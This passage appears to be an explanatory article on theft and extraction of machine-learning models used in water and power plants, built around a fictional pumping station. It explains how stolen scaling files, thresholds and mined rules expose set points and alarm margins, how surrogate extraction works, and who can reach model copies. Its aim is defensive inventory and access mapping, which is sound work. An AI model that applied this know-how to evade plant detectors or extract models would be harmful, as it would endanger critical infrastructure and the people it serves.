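# Theft and extraction of AI models trained on critical infrastructure operations

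## Industrial models, the plants they learn from, and the ways they can be stolen

Operators of power grids, water systems and other industrial plants train machine-learning models on records of their own equipment. One model might raise an alarm when readings look wrong, while another forecasts the next day's demand. Because each model reflects a particular plant, someone who obtains a copy, or who can query the original enough times, may learn how that plant runs without entering it. Model theft means obtaining a working copy without permission, either by copying the stored file or by rebuilding the model from its outputs.

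Very few published studies involve stealing a model from a working plant. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory testbeds, simulations and household electricity data, or from fields unrelated to industry, such as image classification. The setting of each finding matters because results from models that classify photographs may not carry over to models of pumps.

### A pumping station and its computers

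Tarnwick is a fictional pumping station. Two pumps push treated water uphill into a tank, which feeds a small town by gravity. Sensors measure the water level in the tank, the pressure on the outlet side of the pumps and the flow into the pipe. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer, reads the sensors and follows fixed logic, starting a pump when the level falls to 2.0 metres and stopping it at 4.5 metres.

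Tarnwick is unstaffed. Its PLC reports by radio to a control room some kilometres away, where operators watch several stations on one screen and can override the local logic. This arrangement is called supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA. A fact sheet from the National Drinking Water Clearinghouse uses the term for the whole system of central computer, communications equipment, PLCs and sensors, but engineers also use it for the supervising computer and its screens alone. The historian, a database that runs alongside that computer, stores the plant's sensor readings and equipment states over time. Tarnwick's historian keeps one set of readings every fifteen minutes, and nearly everything a model could learn about the station passes through it.

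All of this is operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The office computers that handle billing and email are information technology (IT). The Purdue model, the usual map of how OT and IT fit together, sorts equipment into levels, from physical machinery such as pumps at the bottom to corporate systems at the top.

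In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance with seven partner agencies on using AI in OT. It includes a table of AI uses at each Purdue level. Applied to Tarnwick, it looks like this:

| Purdue level | At Tarnwick | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Mainly a source of training data |
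| 1, local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA computer and operator screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3, site-wide supervision | The historian | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | The utility's offices | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together |

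Predictive models typically sit at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is. It does show that one kind of model, such as anomaly detection, can be used in places as different as the PLC cabinet, the control room and the business network. People who can reach a model in the cabinet can seldom reach one on an office server.

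### How an anomaly detector works

An anomaly detector learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Some detectors monitor network traffic, and others monitor the physical readings themselves. Much of the attack research targets reconstruction-based detectors, which belong to the second group. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes this design in full.

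Training begins with a stretch of historian data from a period that the engineers believe to be normal. The detector needs no examples of attacks, which is a large part of its appeal, since an operator could hardly collect them without damaging the plant. The engineers first put every sensor on a common scale. A usual method, which Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, apply to a water-treatment testbed, takes the lowest and highest value of each sensor in the training data and computes

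scaled reading = (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If Tarnwick's tank ranged between 2.0 and 4.5 metres during training, a level of 3.5 metres becomes 0.60.

The scaled readings then go into an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. It takes the readings from the last few time steps and outputs one reconstructed value per sensor for the current time step. A narrow middle layer usually keeps it from simply copying the numbers, so it has to use the relationships between them. For example, when a pump runs, outlet pressure is higher and the tank level soon rises. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its reconstructions of normal data as close as possible to the real readings. The network tends to reconstruct a combination of readings badly if it is unlike anything in the training data, so the detector treats a bad reconstruction as a sign of trouble.

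Mean squared error measures how bad the reconstruction is. It is the squared difference between each sensor's reading and its reconstruction, averaged over the sensors. For example, Tarnwick's readings one afternoon might be as follows.

| Sensor | Scaled reading | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Outlet pressure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
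| Flow | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 0.26, so their mean across the three readings is about 0.087. If the detector's threshold is 0.05, this moment counts as abnormal. Because the errors are squared, the flow meter accounts for almost all of the total. The score shows only that the three readings do not fit together as they did during training, so an operator cannot tell from it whether the meter has failed, a pipe has burst or somebody has falsified a value.

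The threshold also comes from the training data. In the detector that Erba and colleagues studied, it is the 99.5th percentile of the training errors, a value that only one normal reading in 200 exceeded. This ties the threshold to one plant. With 43 sensors instead of three, the same two errors would give an average of 0.006, and a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would miss them.

Even at a rate of one in 200, Tarnwick's 96 sets of readings a day would cause three or four false alarms in an ordinary week. The detector therefore averages the error over a time window and raises an alarm only if the average exceeds the threshold. A longer window reduces false alarms but delays real ones. With a window of three readings, if the two before the odd afternoon reading had errors of 0.010 and 0.012, the average is 0.036 and no alarm sounds. If the next reading is just as odd, the average rises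 to 0.062 and the alarm sounds, fifteen minutes later than it would have without the window.

There are variations on this basic design. Koistinen and colleagues replace the autoencoder with a network that treats sensors as points in a graph and learns which sensors depend on which others. They apply the threshold to sudden jumps in the error, so that slow drift in the plant's behaviour sets off fewer alarms. They aim for one false alarm per thousand readings, or about one every three hours if the sensors are read every ten seconds. That rate holds only while the plant behaves as it did when they calibrated the threshold.

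### Forecasters, recommendations and assistants

Most other industrial models are decision-support models, which forecast, recommend or answer questions for operators but don't control equipment. A forecasting model at Tarnwick might use past flow, the weather and the day of the week to predict the town's demand for each hour of the next day. Predictive-maintenance models forecast machine failures. In a hypothetical example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, one such model uses sensor readings and maintenance records to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead.

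Recommendation models also propose an action, for instance filling the tank overnight while electricity is cheap. An operator still decides, but the proposal is useful only if it stays within the station's real limits, such as how low the tank may safely go.

A language-model assistant uses ordinary sentences to answer questions such as "What does this alarm mean?" or "When did we last service pump two?" It can hold plant information in its parameters, if it was trained on company documents, or it can look the documents up each time someone asks. Copying the model file would capture the information in the parameters but not the information the assistant looks up. The agencies write in their guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

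### Three ways to lose a model's secrets

File theft is the simplest way to steal a model. An attacker with access to a place where the model is stored, such as a server or a backup, obtains the original parameters and any supporting files stored with them. Tarnwick's network, for example, outputs numbers mostly between 0 and 1, which a stranger cannot convert to metres without the scaling file. That file gives the limits, 2.0 and 4.5 metres, which are also the levels at which the PLC starts and stops the pumps.

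The literature on attacks against AI mostly leaves out file theft. NIST (2025) treats attacks on the platform that hosts a model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity in its taxonomy of AI attacks, whose vocabulary much of the field uses. This division is sensible, but a plant that checks itself only against a list of AI attacks could overlook a copy of its detector on a contractor's laptop.

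An attacker can extract a model without access to its file by submitting inputs and using the outputs to build an approximate copy, called a surrogate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also distinguishes extraction from direct theft, and describes the basic procedure, in which the attacker collects inputs, records the model's output for each, and trains a new model on the pairs. The new model need not share the original's internal design. More careful attackers choose each new input where their current surrogate is least certain, to get more from a limited query budget (the number of inputs whose outputs they can obtain).

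How much each answer reveals depends on its form. A forecaster returns real numbers, and a detector might display its error of 0.087, but a bare "alarm" or "no alarm" reveals far less. According to *FlowGuard* (2026), a study of model stealing against intrusion detectors for energy systems, many such detectors in practice return only a verdict of attack or benign. This makes extraction harder but still possible, since a surrogate can learn from verdicts alone if it has enough of them.

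In training-data leakage, the attacker wants facts about the plant and may never obtain a usable model. The attack can start from a model file, a model's outputs or the updates that sites exchange in federated learning, where several sites train one model together but keep their raw data local. Membership inference tests whether a particular record or site was in the training data, for example whether Tarnwick contributed to a vendor's model. Property inference is used to learn a general fact about the data or its source, such as whether the station has a standby pump. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn, without giving measurements, that short-lived process data such as pressures and flow rates may persist "(statistically)" in a model after training.

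Stealing a model can also expose its training data, because a thief who has the file can search it for traces of that data for as long as they like, with no operator watching. NIST notes that extraction, too, is often a step towards another attack and seldom the goal itself.

### What an attacker knows, and how good a copy is

Access to a model is called white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box if not, but sources differ on how much a white-box attacker must know. NIST requires full knowledge, including the training data, and puts an attacker who has the parameters but not the data in an intermediate "gray-box" class. Erba and colleagues treat knowledge of the data separately and call an attacker white-box who knows the detector's algorithm, parameters and thresholds. A stolen model file with its supporting files therefore gives white-box access by their definition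 but only gray-box access by NIST's, because the training data is missing.

The term "black-box access" causes more confusion, because it may or may not include the ability to query the model. NIST's black-box attacker might well be able to, as any customer of a cloud service can. Erba and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker at a plant knows roughly what kind of detector is running but cannot test inputs on it, since every test would risk setting off the alarm. Their assumption seems right for a detector wired into a control room, but much less so for a forecasting model that a vendor offers through a web page. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an attack works "with only black-box access" unless they also know whether the attacker could query the model.

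*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of a surrogate model. Accuracy is how often the surrogate is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original, right or wrong. If Tarnwick's detector misjudges 40 of 1,000 readings, a surrogate that repeats all 1,000 verdicts has a fidelity of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.96. A surrogate that judges every reading correctly has a fidelity of 0.96 and an accuracy of 1.00. Someone who wants a free detector for their own plant would prefer the accurate surrogate, but someone who wants to know what Tarnwick's detector will miss needs the faithful one, because it reproduces the detector's mistakes.

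A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If the original model raises an alarm on 2 per cent of readings, a worthless surrogate that never raises one agrees with it 98 per cent of the time. Jagielski and colleagues worked with image classifiers and counted only matching labels, but for a forecasting model, fidelity has to measure how close the two models' outputs are.

Stealing a model's file gives an attacker its exact weights, which querying the model cannot guarantee. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights and bias that feed a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues argue that extraction can at best produce a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the original on every possible input while its internal numbers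 may differ. For most purposes, such a model would serve an attacker as well as the original, but it is hard to achieve, and ordinary surrogates fall well short.

### The plants in the research

Plant owners seldom release operating data, so researchers keep returning to a few public datasets, most of them about water.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water treatment plant with six stages at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* gives its capacity as about 19 litres a minute, or 27 cubic metres a day, roughly what two hundred people use at home. According to SUTD, the plant's best-known dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days in 2015, with seven days of normal running and four days in which researchers launched 41 attacks.

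The neighbouring testbed, WADI (Water Distribution), is a three-stage distribution network with two elevated reservoirs and six tanks that stand in for consumers. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* gives its capacity as about 38 litres a minute. According to SUTD, the original dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks, recorded from 123 sensors and actuators. Both testbeds use real pumps, PLCs and water, but they are small, lack years of wear, and don't supply a town whose water use changes with the seasons.

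BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, was a competition that ended in 2017, and its data come from a simulator. WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)* lists a year of normal operation, about six months with partly labelled attacks and a three-month test set, each with 43 columns of readings. The network, called C-Town, has 388 junctions and 11 pumps according to WaterFutures' *C-Town*, which makes it far larger than either testbed. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) calls it a real-world system, but *04 Calibration Networks* (Ostfeld, 2016) describes the town as hypothetical.

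Even "normal" data from a testbed can include unusual operation. SUTD issued a second version of the SWaT normal data because the first half-hour showed a tank being emptied for maintenance, and it later removed WADI data from periods when the plant was unstable. A detector trained on the uncorrected files would have learned to treat both as ordinary behaviour.

Erba and colleagues trained the autoencoder design on the WADI testbed and on a re-created version of BATADAL, a simulated network. Its recall, the share of attack periods it flagged, was 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL, and it mistakenly flagged about 1 per cent of normal readings. Recall fell much further when the attacker also falsified the reported readings.

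## Listing what each model knows about the plant

Operators need to know what a stranger would learn from a model's files before they can decide how well to protect it. An inventory of each model's parts gives them this information. In its guidance on keeping records of operational technology, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) advises operators to list all the information they hold or share about their systems in five groups: design information, business information, identity and authorisation data, operational data, and assessments of cyber and safety risks. Operational data includes sensor readings and predictions of how equipment will perform. A trained model is harder to classify because one folder can combine condensed readings with control limits and a list of instruments, so each part needs its own row in the inventory.

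### Reading a model's files

Tarnwick's anomaly detector must receive its three readings in a fixed order, so its files include a list of inputs. Names such as "column 1" reveal only the number of inputs, but engineers often keep the historian's tags. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) explains that each tag on the WADI testbed combines a stage number, an instrument type and an index. A list of inputs from WADI therefore also lists the instruments in each stage. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from ASD's ACSC, counts similar knowledge, for example that a particular address belongs to a circuit breaker, among the data most valuable to an adversary.

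The scaling file matches Tarnwick's pump start and stop levels only because the tank stayed between them throughout the period covered by the training data. If heavy demand had once drawn the tank down to 1.7 metres, the file would contain 1.7 and a reader could only guess at the start level. Scaling by average and spread, instead of lowest and highest, reveals less about the limits but still shows where the level usually stands.

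A threshold describes the detector more than the plant. A thief who also had the averaging window could work out how far, and for how long, readings can depart from their expected values before the alarm sounds. The threshold means little without the scaling file, and it becomes obsolete when the operator recalibrates the detector.

The learned weights are usually the largest part of the files and the hardest to read. If Tarnwick's demand forecaster were a linear formula, one weight might show that each degree above 20°C adds six cubic metres to the town's daily use. A neural network spreads the same relationship over thousands of weights, none of which means much alone. But a thief with the file can still run the model. By entering a hot Saturday, then a cold Monday, and so on for enough kinds of day, they could chart the town's demand without seeing any meter readings. The row for the weights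 should therefore list what the model's answers would reveal. Statistical tests are needed to find out whether the weights also expose individual training records.

A language-model assistant that looks documents up needs a searchable store of them, usually with the text intact, and this store may reveal more about the plant than the model does. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to prioritize protecting network diagrams, asset inventories, descriptions of operating sequences, safety-related information, logic diagrams and schematics. The same documents would make an assistant most useful to an engineer. The inventory should list the store separately and name the documents in it, since an assistant that explains alarms needs the alarm manual but probably not the network diagram.

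### What learned sensor graphs match and miss

Graph-based detectors contain learned links between sensors, which are closer to a diagram of the plant. If those links followed the plant's pipes and control loops, a thief could read the layout from the model file.

In the design by Koistinen and colleagues, training can give each sensor a list of 128 numbers. To compare two sensors, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a large total means a strong link. With only two numbers per sensor, outlet pressure at Tarnwick might have the list (0.8, 0.6), flow (0.6, 0.8) and tank level (−0.6, 0.8). Pressure and flow then score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while pressure and tank level score 0. Someone reading the file would correctly conclude that pressure and flow behave alike. The model also computes a second set of links from the latest readings, which a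 thief cannot reproduce from the file alone. Engineers can replace the learned lists with their own map of the plant, and a thief would then find the map itself.

Koistinen and colleagues read the links from their trained model each time it raised an alarm on data from the SWaT testbed. They compared the links around the suspect sensors with the testbed's documented layout and with published accounts of which components affect which. Of 20 alarms, 15 correctly identified an attacked or directly affected component, and in 12 cases the links were right or partly right. In one case, the links joined two distant stages that earlier research had shown to affect each other.

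Some of the 12 cases were marked generously, since a link could count as partly right if it ran in the wrong direction or only reached the right part of the plant. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts in the system, had also given the model a rough map that joined all the components within each stage and connected the stages to one another. Without such a map, noisy correlations could dominate, and the model often linked pumps or valves just because they behaved alike, even when they were far apart and had no causal connection. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the layout the model can recover from training alone.

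A detector can work almost as well with meaningless links in its graph, so its success is weak evidence that the graph resembles the plant and can't replace a direct comparison of the two. *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests the Graph Deviation Network, the detector that inspired Koistinen and colleagues' design, with several graphs of SWaT. The detector scored 0.85 out of 1 with the graph it had learned, 0.85 with the testbed's real layout and 0.83 with a random graph. The choice of graph mattered more to a second type of network. According to *GSLAD* (2026), the graph in most methods of this kind serves mainly as an intermediate step in the computation.

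Some researchers build detectors intended to learn cause and effect. *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares three of these with ordinary deep learning on testbed data. On SWaT, their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, while one of the ordinary detectors scored 0.79. But F1 also measures detection, so a high score would not prove that the causal links are real.

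Other models contain the layout by design. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for water networks that uses the network's hydraulic layout and physical conservation laws. Whoever fills in the inventory should therefore check whether each graph was learned or supplied, because a supplied graph is as sensitive as the engineering drawing it came from, while a learned one gives unreliable hints about the layout.

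### Rules and control logic recovered from data

Rule-based detectors don't need such interpretation. An invariant rule is a pattern in which one condition has always been true whenever another was. At Tarnwick, one might be "whenever the level is below 2.0 metres, a pump is running". Engineers usually write these rules from the plant's design, but Feng and colleagues mined them from the operating logs of WADI and SWaT.

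The method first turns each moment in the log into a set of simple statements. For a pump, the statement is that it is on or off. For a sensor, some statements describe how its reading is changing, for example whether a tank is filling or draining. Others concern the values at which equipment switches, which are in effect the plant's set points. To find these values, the method collects every moment at which, say, a pump started, and looks for a reading or combination of readings that followed the same pattern each time. It then derives rules from statements that always occur together, and drops any rule that rests on too few moments or that another rule already covers.

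The method produced 3,259 rules from 12 days of WADI data, whereas the researchers could derive only 22 from the design, even with help from the testbed's operators. For SWaT, the method produced 5,805 rules, compared with 38 from the design. About 65 per cent of the method's SWaT rules connected non-neighbouring stages, which the design-based rules did not cover.

These counts exaggerate how much the rules reveal. Many of the rules overlap, and a rule that held for 12 days may reflect the demand schedule of those days rather than a physical necessity. When Feng and colleagues accepted a higher rate of false alarms, the count for the same WADI plant rose to 45,847. Still, individual rules can be more exact than the documents. One design rule for WADI used a limit of 60 and caused 55 false positives in the test data, while the mined version used a limit of about 59.04 and caused none.

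Feng and colleagues learned their rules from plant data rather than extracting them from an existing model. But the result is itself a detector, stored as a list of readable statements about the plant. An inventory should rate that file as highly as a description of the control logic.

*SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the control logic itself. Its purpose is defensive. Defenders who know how a PLC normally responds to its inputs can raise an alarm when an attacker has changed its program. This method too learns from scratch, using only the PLC's inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes a formula one symbol at a time, and a score for how well the formula reproduces the PLC's outputs guides the next proposals. A penalty on complexity discourages long formulas that merely fit the noise. The method also allows for controllers that switch between several modes,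 provided they don't switch too often.

This took about four hours on SWaT data and yielded 15 rules that held throughout the training period. The researchers also tested the method on a simulation of a power grid's frequency control, where they knew the true logic. It estimated the threshold for switching between two modes at 0.098, close to the correct value of 0.1. The formulas were less accurate, and in one mode several coefficients were wrong by more than a fifth. One of the SWaT rules includes the cube of a sensor reading, which an engineer is unlikely to have programmed. Such a formula may predict what the controller does under familiar conditions without matching its code. Zhou and colleagues also list logic that their method cannot recover, including interrupts, programs with dozens of conditional branches, and advanced controllers that solve an optimisation problem to choose each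 action.

They worked from data because several state-owned operators they had dealt with classify PLC code as confidential and will not show it even to security vendors under contract. Operators do usually let those vendors record the PLC's inputs and outputs. This matters for any inventory because, if part of the logic can be recovered from such recordings, these operators are already sharing some of what the confidential code contains.

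Both studies show that plant data can reveal rules, but neither shows that a thief could recover the same rules from an autoencoder or forecaster trained on that data. Such a model may have lost much of the detail, particularly if its inputs leave out pump and valve states.

### Lasting and short-lived knowledge

The value of a stolen fact depends partly on how long it stays true. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish engineering configuration data, such as schematics and logic diagrams, from "ephemeral" OT data, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates. According to ASD's ACSC, configuration data is unlikely to change in five years and may last for 20 or more. Ephemeral data is also valuable because it can show what an organisation or its customers are doing, or how the control system works.

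Tarnwick's outlet pressure at 14:15 last Tuesday was of little use by Wednesday, but ten thousand such readings could show when residents get up, how fast the tank drains and at what level the pumps start. Training condenses readings in this way, which gives some support to the agencies' warning that such data may persist statistically in a model. A model that preserves the pumps' start level holds a fact that may stay true for years, even if it preserves none of the individual readings.

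This warning is plausible for switching points, because Feng and colleagues obtained them from ordinary logs by rule mining. There is less evidence for wider claims. *Contrastive Learning for Privacy Enhancements in Industrial Internet of Things*, a review by Liu, Machacy and Kuniyilh (2026), lists production rates, equipment use and control logic among the things industrial data can encode, but it does not test a plant's model for any of them.

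A utility that deletes its historian records after two years but keeps every model it trained on them still has part of those records in the models. The inventory should therefore give the period that each model's training data covers and include models no longer in use.

### How far the model stands in for the plant

Most detectors and forecasters do not fully represent the plant, so someone who has the model does not necessarily understand the plant.

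A detector can work well from correlations without representing causes. In Tarnwick's normal data, pressure and flow rise together because starting a pump raises both. The detector needs only this pattern, and its three inputs do not include the pumps. If someone partly closed a valve downstream, pressure would rise while flow fell. The detector would probably raise an alarm because this combination differs from the normal pattern, but nobody could have learned from its files that closing the valve has this effect.

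Training on normal operation also leaves out everything the plant has never done. Suppose the rim of Tarnwick's tank is at 5.0 metres. No reading in the training data exceeds 4.5 metres, so the model contains nothing about the rim, and its output for a level of 4.9 metres is a guess. Feng and colleagues found a related limit in their own method. Without data from the plant's full range of operation, it may produce rules that cause many false alarms.

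Models also go out of date. When Koistinen and colleagues applied a detector trained on SWaT's 2015 data to normal data from 2017, it raised three or four false alarms an hour, although they had aimed for one every three hours. Resetting the threshold with 2017 data kept false alarms down on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks reliably. They suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed. Theft of a retired model can still expose accurate facts about the plant, because the tank's dimensions and the PLC's set points may stay the same after the detector stops being useful.

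A process model normally contains no passwords, network diagrams or hazard studies. It may also contain little about safety systems, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, because normal operation seldom reaches their limits. A thief with only Tarnwick's detector would not know how to reach the PLC over the network, or what would stop the pumps if the pressure climbed too high. The assistant's document store could supply both. NCSC calls this an aggregation risk, meaning that pieces of information together can enable an attack that none of them would allow alone. The inventory should therefore note which items become more useful in combination, such as a threshold and its scaling file.

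### A completed inventory for Tarnwick

Suppose Tarnwick uses its autoencoder, a demand forecaster, a model that recommends pump schedules, and an assistant. It is also trying out two more detectors, one based on rules and one on a graph that its engineers supplied. The engineers rate the sensitivity of each item by how an attacker could use it. Their ratings adapt NCSC's distinction between information that helps an attacker understand a system, choose targets in it, and cause an effect. NCSC gives set-point limits as an example of the last kind. At Tarnwick, "low" means general background, "medium" means help in understanding the process or identifying equipment, and "high" means something an attacker could use directly to cause harm or avoid an alarm.

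To check whether an item is available elsewhere, the engineers work through questions that ASD's ACSC suggests, such as whether vendors, service technicians or consultants have copies, and whether any remain in emails, on laptops, in backups or in the cloud. An item with a second copy is no less sensitive, but securing the model will do little to protect it until someone also deals with the other copy.

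The scaling file is tiny, but it rates higher than the autoencoder's weights because it gives the pumps' start and stop levels in a form anyone can read. These ratings are judgements about a fictional station, and a plant with different models would need to make its own.

| Model and part | What a reader would learn | Sensitivity | Useful lifetime | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder: input names | Which historian tags hold tank level, pressure and flow | Medium | 10 years or more | Historian; contractor's drawings |
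| Autoencoder: scaling ranges | Pump start and stop levels; normal range of pressure and flow | High | Until engineers change the set points, often years | PLC program; operators' manual |
| Autoencoder: threshold and window | How large and how long a departure can be before an alarm; needs the scaling ranges | High | Months, until the next recalibration | Detector vendor's copy |
| Autoencoder: weights | Which combinations of readings are normal | Medium | A few years, until major equipment changes | Anyone with the historian data could train a similar model |
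| Graph detector on trial: supplied map | How the pumps, pipe, tank and sensors connect | Medium | 20 years or more | Engineering drawings |
| Rule detector on trial: rule list | Much of the pump control logic, with set points, in plain words | High | Until engineers change the logic, often years | PLC program; partly recoverable from historian data |
| Demand forecaster: weights | The town's water use by hour, day and weather | Medium | A few years | Flow records; rough estimates from population |
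| Schedule recommender: limits | Lowest permitted tank level; hours of cheap electricity | High | Years for the level; about a year for the tariff | Operators' manual; published tariff |
| Assistant: document store | Alarm manual, logic diagrams, safety shutdown limits, maintenance records | High | 20 years or more for the diagrams | Office document system; contractors; old emails |
| Assistant: parameters | General engineering knowledge, since nobody trained it on Tarnwick's documents | Low | Not specific to the plant | The same model is publicly available |

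## Tracing who can reach a model and how it could be taken

Tarnwick's inventory lists what each model contains and where else the same information exists, but not who can reach each copy. Usually more people can reach a copy than the operator expects, and their access varies. An administrator may be able to read the model file, while a customer of a cloud service can only submit inputs and an operator sees only the alarms.

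### From historian export to retirement

Suppose the utility hired a vendor to build Tarnwick's anomaly detector. An engineer first exports a year of normal readings from the historian. With one set of readings every fifteen minutes, the file has 35,040 rows and takes up little more than a megabyte, so the engineer may email it. Before the model has been built, all the plant data it will be trained on is in at least two mailboxes.

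Data exported for an outside vendor may be more useful to a thief than the historian it came from. *Intellectual Property Theft in Operational Technology Environments* (Hanrahan and Lacy, 2023) says that a historian may hold raw sensor data without the context needed to interpret it, sometimes by design. An engineer preparing the data for a vendor will probably add that context, such as units and a note on what each column measures.

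The vendor trains the detector on rented cloud servers. Its data scientists can read the data and the model, and can query the model as often as they like. The cloud host's administrators may also be able to read both, depending on how the vendor encrypts them. A careless setup can expose them to anyone on the internet. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some of them belonging to large technology companies. Such tools can expose models, training datasets and sometimes the raw data behind them. The finding covers machine learning in general rather than industrial models specifically, and the exposed files were not necessarily stolen.

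The finished detector goes into the vendor's model repository, as does a new version after each recalibration. An integrator, a contractor who connects equipment from different suppliers, downloads the current version to install at the utility and may keep a copy on a laptop in case the installation fails.

Once deployed, the detector runs on a server beside the historian. The utility's OT administrators can read the detector's files, and so can the integrator if the utility allows remote maintenance. Operators see the alarms. If the historian also records the detector's error, everyone with a historian account can see that too, which might include the company that services the pumps.

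A nightly backup of the whole server includes both the model and its scaling file. Anyone who restores the backup on their own computer has a working detector and doesn't need a connection to the control room. Backup administrators often work for the IT department or an outside company, so the plant's controls on OT access may not cover them.

When the utility replaces the detector, the old version stays in the repository, on the laptop and in the backups until somebody deletes it. Former contractors may keep their accounts too.

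| Stage | Can read the files | Can query the model | Can see its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Historian administrators, the engineer and vendor staff (data only) | Nobody | Nobody |
| Training | Vendor's data scientists; possibly the cloud host | Vendor's data scientists | Vendor's data scientists; utility engineers who review test results |
| Storage | Vendor's developers; the integrator | Anyone who downloads a copy | Anyone who runs that copy |
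| Deployment | OT administrators; an integrator with remote access | Only someone who can alter the readings it receives | Operators; historian users, perhaps including an equipment vendor |
| Backup | Backup administrators; an off-site storage company | Anyone who restores a copy | Anyone who runs that copy |
| Retirement | Anyone who still has an old copy | Anyone who still has an old copy | Readers of old alarm logs |

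The table has no row for intruders because they gain the access of whichever account or computer they take over. An intruder with an operator's stolen password might see only alarms, while one with the integrator's could obtain the model file.

The list of parties who can reach a model is longer when the model is shared. If the vendor trains one forecaster on data from several utilities and sells it to all of them, every customer can query a model trained partly on Tarnwick's data. In federated learning, the organisation that combines the sites' model updates also receives material derived from each site's data. Tarnwick's own contract with the vendor may not mention any of these parties.

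### Why a live detector is hard to query

Extraction requires outputs for many inputs, and a detector in a control room supplies them slowly. To test an input on Tarnwick's detector, an attacker would have to falsify readings on their way from the PLC, and the detector accepts one set every fifteen minutes. At that rate, 10,000 tests would take 104 days. With an averaging window of three readings, each verdict depends on three inputs, so an attacker who wanted a separate verdict on each test would have to let two normal sets of readings follow each test. 10,000 tests would then take more than ten months.

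The operators would probably notice long before that. If one in ten of these spaced-out tests set off the alarm, they would see about three extra alarms a day at a station that normally has fewer than four a week. The attacker can't avoid this by submitting only harmless inputs, because tests that never raise an alarm reveal little about where the threshold lies. These figures support Erba and colleagues' assumption that a black-box attacker cannot test inputs on a live detector.

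Testing a live system can also disturb the plant. For example, an operator who sees a false tank level might override the pumps. Some methods for decoding industrial network traffic carry a similar risk, since they deliberately disturb a control loop and look for the effect in the messages. In *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider this infeasible in a working plant because changing a controller's behaviour can compromise safety.

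The assumption that nobody can query a live detector has exceptions. Engineers commissioning a detector may feed it faults on purpose and expect alarms, so a member of the project team could collect the detector's outputs without attracting attention. Someone who can read both the sensor readings and the alarm log can also gather pairs of inputs and outputs without submitting anything. Tarnwick would produce 35,040 such pairs a year. Nearly all would be normal readings with no alarm, so they would be a poor guide to what the detector will miss. A log of the numerical error would reveal much more than a log of alarms.

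An intruder can learn about the plant even if the detector is protected from queries. The black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' study eavesdrops on messages between the PLCs and the SCADA system and trains a separate model on them. Erba and colleagues also point out that flaws in the detector's computer or the historian server could give an attacker another way in, but they don't model those cases.

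Network traffic can contain values that the historian never receives. On the SWaT testbed, Sheng and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of messages carrying process values stayed at the control level, below the supervisory systems. Many of these messages repeat readings from the same sensor, so the figure doesn't mean that the historian misses 95 per cent of the sensors. Their method, which adds no traffic to the network, finds regularly repeated exchanges in recorded traffic and uses historian records to work out which bytes represent which sensor or actuator.

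Sheng and colleagues designed the method for defenders whose documentation is missing or out of date. It doesn't work on encrypted messages, and an outsider would need the historian records as well as the traffic. But a security vendor that receives a copy of a plant's traffic for monitoring may have both. If it does, the utility should include the vendor in its access map, even if the vendor has never handled a model.

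### Cloud services, test copies and edge devices

A model on a vendor's cloud service lacks most of the obstacles that protect a live detector. If Tarnwick's demand forecaster runs on such a service, an attacker with a paid account or a customer's stolen password can submit made-up weather and flow figures without setting off a control-room alarm. At one query a second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours. The vendor can record and limit queries, but the utility won't know about unusual ones unless the vendor shares its logs.

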